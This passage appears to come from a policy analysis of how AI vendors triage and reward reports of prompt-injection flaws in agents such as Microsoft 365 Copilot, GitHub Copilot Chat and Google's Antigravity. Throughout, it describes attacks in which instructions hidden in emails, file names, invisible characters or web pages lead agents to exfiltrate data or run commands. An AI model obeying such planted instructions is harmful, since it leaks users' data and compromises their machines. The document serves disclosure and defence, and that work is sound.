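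Microsoft received the report in January 2025, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published a CVE in June. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has since begun stripping embedded images and links in that format from outside content, and that its patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These changes close routes into and out of Copilot, but they don't help the model tell an instruction from the text it is supposed to summarize.

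Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later case involving the consumer version of Copilot. Researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't make it run a prompt automatically. Copilot explained why this was impossible, and they kept asking follow-up questions. While refusing, it disclosed an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. The researchers built a link with that setting, and it worked.

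If a victim clicked such a link, the attacker's prompt could have made Copilot search their connected email, files and calendar, then send out the results by opening a web address that contained them. The researchers also showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Those instructions would remain after the user changed their password.

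Varonis reported all this in December 2025, and Microsoft released its patches on August 18, 2026. Microsoft gave the chain a CVE and a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft didn't disclose how it fixed the problem, but TechRadar speculates that it instructed Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That alone would have been a poor repair, because the link would still have worked for anyone who knew about it.

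### The folder that the user had trusted

Microsoft took a different view of the GitHub Copilot Chat flaw that Tenable reported in 2025. The attacker put an instruction in a file's name. Copilot Chat included file names in its prompt, so a programmer only had to open the folder and type "hello" for the assistant to read the file and follow further instructions inside it. The attack didn't work on every attempt, but in Tenable's demonstration the assistant ran a program that sent a file's contents to an outside website.

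Tenable had trouble submitting the report because GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. A month after first writing to GitHub, Tenable noticed that the tool had become open source and that its new security page directed reports to Microsoft. In October, Microsoft decided that the behavior wasn't a vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the feature that asks users whether they trust a folder. Tenable reproduced the attack again later that month, and Microsoft passed the new evidence to its engineers.

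Microsoft's position makes sense for ordinary software. A programmer who trusts a project will often run its programs, and a malicious project can do damage without an AI model. But someone who trusts a folder enough to work on its code hasn't obviously agreed to let their assistant follow instructions in a file name.

### What separates the two groups

The table sets the cases side by side. For the Microsoft cases, the comparison concerns fixes and CVEs, not bounties.

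| Report | What the attacker could do | Vendor's response | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Steal company data through an unopened email | Fixed, with a CVE | Routes in and out of Copilot |
| CoSnitch | Steal personal data after one click | Fixed, with a CVE | Not disclosed |
| Pillar's file-search flaw | Run commands despite the strictest setting | Fixed and rewarded | Handling of a search tool's input, judging by the cause |
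| Rehberger's five Antigravity flaws | Run commands and steal data | Known issues, no reward | Fixes promised |
| Mindgard's backdoor | Run a command at every launch | Closed, reopened, sent to the product team | Undecided in November 2025 |
| Copilot Chat file names | Run a program if the user approves | Not a vulnerability | No fix planned |

Impact doesn't explain very well why vendors treated these reports differently. A backdoor that survives reinstallation is at least as serious as a leaked email. Impact is a good guide to what vendors' written rules cover, but for Antigravity, Google's list of known issues took precedence over it. The model's weakness doesn't explain the difference either, since in practically every case the agent followed instructions it should have ignored or at least questioned.

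The clearest difference is whether the attack defeated a protection the vendor had promised. EchoLeak got around a link filter and a list of approved sites, and Pillar's flaw defeated Secure Mode. Rehberger made Antigravity use a connected service without approval, but he didn't bypass anything, because Antigravity had no approval step for those services. Microsoft made the same distinction in Windows, where it began treating a silent gain of administrator privileges as a vulnerability once it had promised to prevent it.

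Vendors are also much more willing to fix an attack when they can't say the user accepted the risk. The EchoLeak victim had only asked Copilot a work question, whereas the Copilot Chat victim had trusted a folder and approved an action.

Mindgard's report doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because its attack bypassed several settings and Google still closed the report. Most likely, a triager matched it to the closest entry on the list without checking which protections had failed. Six cases are too few to confirm the pattern, and researchers are more likely to publicize refusals that annoyed them.

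If the pattern holds, it gives vendors a bad incentive. A company that ships fewer protections may owe fewer fixes and rewards, because a product with no approval step can't have a flaw that bypasses one. The missing approval step left Antigravity's users worse off, but Google's bounty program treated it as a known issue.

### Building the whole attack

To earn a bounty for an attack on an agent, a researcher usually has to demonstrate the complete path from the hidden text to the harm. GitHub explicitly requires this for Copilot. The requirement is sensible up to a point, because a complete attack shows engineers where they could interrupt it, and having to demonstrate one discourages people from reporting every sentence that confuses a model.

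EchoLeak shows how much work this can take. If Aim had stopped after getting its email past the classifier, it would have had another prompt injection, which many programs would call known. Beating the link filter too would have given it an attack that needed a click, and adding the image would have given it one that the app blocked. Aim could steal data without a click only after it also got around the list of approved sites. Yet the hole in the link filter was an ordinary bug, and Microsoft could have fixed it whether or not anybody had found the rest of the chain.

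A researcher who finds one piece of an attack therefore has a reason not to report it until they find the others. Someone else may be withholding the missing piece for the same reason. Security companies such as Aim and Varonis can spend weeks on an attack chain, partly because the publicity helps them sell products, but a student or hobbyist may not be able to.

Findings that look worthless under the usual rules can be the first step in an attack. A chatbot describing its own safeguards harms nobody, but CoSnitch began with that kind of conversation. OWASP doesn't regard a leaked system prompt as a vulnerability in itself. Mindgard disagrees with that guidance because it based its attack on a strongly worded sentence in Antigravity's system prompt. A program can accommodate both views by recording the leak without paying for it, then giving the researcher some credit if it later turns out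 to matter.

The demand for proof also pushes researchers toward more dangerous demonstrations. Security researchers traditionally prove that they can run commands on a computer by opening its calculator. Rehberger points out that this proves little about Antigravity, because the model may allow the calculator because it is harmless but refuse something malicious. So he had to show the agent downloading and running code from an outside server. He left the details of his attacks out of his article.

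### The same way in, a year later

After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the people who had discovered it found three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Simonovich (2026) announced them in *ReLeak* on December 3, 2026, by which time their company had become part of Cato Networks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three begin as EchoLeak did, with an email the victim doesn't open, and that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of them.

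The attacks differ in how the data gets out. One again uses the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetches. In another, Copilot saves a document with a link containing confidential data, which leaks when Microsoft's background software processes the document. The last uses the sandbox in which Copilot runs Python code. Microsoft had meant to cut the sandbox off from the network, but the researchers found a way around this.

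Microsoft patched the three flaws separately, on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and each has its own CVE. Cato knows of no affected customers, but it thinks "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, because Copilot still can't reliably tell outside content from legitimate instructions.

Microsoft still patches the routes through which Copilot can leak data, because closing one blocks every attack that relies on it. Suppose attackers know 40 ways to word an email that fools Copilot, and Copilot has three such routes, which makes 120 possible attacks. Training the model to resist one wording removes three of them, while closing one route removes 40. Microsoft can also pay three bounties, one for each route, without having to decide which of the 40 wordings are duplicates. So bounty programs have a workable way to count flaws in agents, but not jailbreaks of a plain chatbot.

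However, when Microsoft adds a feature that gives data a fourth way out, all 40 wordings become useful to attackers again. Faisal notes that Copilot's ability to display images, write files and run code each gave data a new way to leave. Microsoft could be closing exits one at a time for as long as it keeps adding features.

Lisichkin reaches a similar conclusion about coding agents. Any input that a tool passes to the command line could contain the next flaw, so he wants vendors to isolate what agents run instead of relying on checking each input. Designs such as CaMeL go further by keeping untrusted text away from the tools, but agents lose some usefulness. A report that shows only how an attacker can inject instructions could still help a vendor decide whether the protection is now worth that loss, even though it doesn't identify a data leak the vendor could block.

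The Python flaw also shows how an unpaid finding can become more serious when combined with others. When Russell ran commands in Copilot's isolated environment, Microsoft answered that he hadn't crossed a security boundary. ReLeak combined code execution with an injected email and a way onto the network, and Microsoft rated the result critical.

### How the risk moves to users

When a vendor postpones fixing a behavior, it usually warns people about it. Antigravity shows new users a warning that an agent could leak their data. But the recommended settings, which PromptArmor accepted by clicking "next", let the agent decide when to ask a person for approval. A main feature of the product is a screen for managing several agents at once, most of them in the background. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that people working this way will check every action and keep the agents away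 from sensitive data.

A warning helps users who can act on it. Willison suggests giving coding agents only the credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gets little. Rehberger advises users to turn off automatic commands and disable dangerous tools. An experienced programmer can follow this advice, but Mindgard couldn't find any setting that stopped its attack, and nobody can spot instructions in invisible characters by reading the code.

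Users may also have little choice about accepting the risk. Antigravity is built on Microsoft's VS Code editor and, like it, asks whether the user trusts a folder. A user who answers no in VS Code can still do most ordinary work, but Mindgard found that answering no in Antigravity leaves the agent stuck on a loading message forever. Antigravity's question also mentioned only the theft or loss of data, although a malicious project could take over the computer. Google can't treat a yes as informed consent, and Microsoft's defense of Workspace Trust wouldn't work as well for Antigravity.

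Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Tenable warned that programmers may approve an agent's actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup program is a normal step in many projects. It also found that an attacker could reduce the number of actions the victim had to approve by planting more files in the project.

Companies may be unable to detect these thefts themselves. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account for sensitive data and send it to an outside address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it in its own monitoring, because the request came from the service's computers rather than the user's. Only the vendor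 could see the data leaving, which makes it harder to justify leaving the problem to customers.

A user's settings can also change how serious an ordinary bug is. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's email. Constantin reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity high by default and critical for people who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

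### How developers inherit a weakness

Many companies build products on models they didn't train, and those products inherit the models' weaknesses. Rehberger first reported that Google's models follow instructions written in invisible text when the company's chatbot was still called Bard. In November 2025, he wrote that Google still hadn't removed the behavior from the model or its API, so every application built on Gemini had it too. He had already demonstrated it in Jules, another of Google's coding agents.

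Google told the security company FireTail in 2025 that the invisible-text trick could only lead to social engineering. That reason for tolerating the behavior applied to a chatbot, whose output a person reads, but it doesn't apply to the agent in Antigravity. Rehberger hid the same kind of text in an entry in a project-tracking service. When a programmer asked the agent to look at the entry, it followed the hidden instructions and let the attacker run commands on the programmer's computer.

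An outside developer could filter out the invisible characters, but only if they know about the problem. If the model vendor closes reports as known without telling customers exactly what it knows, each developer has to rediscover the weakness or wait for a researcher to find it in their product.

Software can pass flaws on in the same way. Antigravity inherited several from Windsurf, where Rehberger had reported them six months earlier. Pillar had already found a flaw in Cursor, a competing product, that resembled the one in Antigravity's search tool. NVIDIA argues that vulnerabilities belong to applications and not to models, and it is right that engineers can often make the repair in the application. But this also means that one weakness in a model can create work for many companies, none of which can remove it.

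### Flaws without a CVE

A company deciding whether to let its staff use a coding agent won't find every known problem in the CVE catalog. EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the three ReLeak flaws received CVEs. Lisichkin cites a CVE for the flaw in Cursor but gives none for the one in Antigravity, even though Google had fixed it and paid a bounty for it. Microsoft didn't consider the Copilot Chat behavior a vulnerability, so anyone who wants to know about it has to find Tenable's advisory.

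Vendors can argue that a CVE matters less for an online service because its main practical use is to tell customers which update to install. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so they had nothing to install. But customers may also want to know whether their data was exposed before the repair. With CoSnitch, it could have been exposed for at least the eight months between the report and the patch.

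An entry doesn't guarantee clear information, either. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Two of the three ReLeak entries were still marked "reserved" when Faisal wrote about them, so anyone who looked them up would have found a number with no description.

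### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law may limit vendors' ability to sell products with acknowledged flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of these requirements apply from December 2027. One requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where this applies based on their assessment of the product's risks.

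The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. The definition doesn't depend on whether a fix exists. On a plain reading, a vendor that lists code execution through prompt injection as a known issue has come close to describing a known exploitable vulnerability. The Act also seems to cover Antigravity, because people install it on their computers. Coverage is less clear for an assistant that exists only as a website, because the Act covers online processing mainly when an installed product or device depends on it.

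Because the requirement depends on a risk assessment, a vendor could reply that the model's susceptibility is a general property and that the product is secure enough if permissions and approval steps contain the harm. That would be a good argument for an agent with strong limits on what it can do, but a poor one for a product that lets the model decide which commands are safe to run.

The Act's reporting duties began earlier, in September 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a vendor can't avoid the first two steps by saying it has no complete fix. A researcher's demonstration alone doesn't trigger these duties, which require reliable evidence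 that a malicious actor has used the flaw. The Act also requires manufacturers to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports, but not to pay for them.
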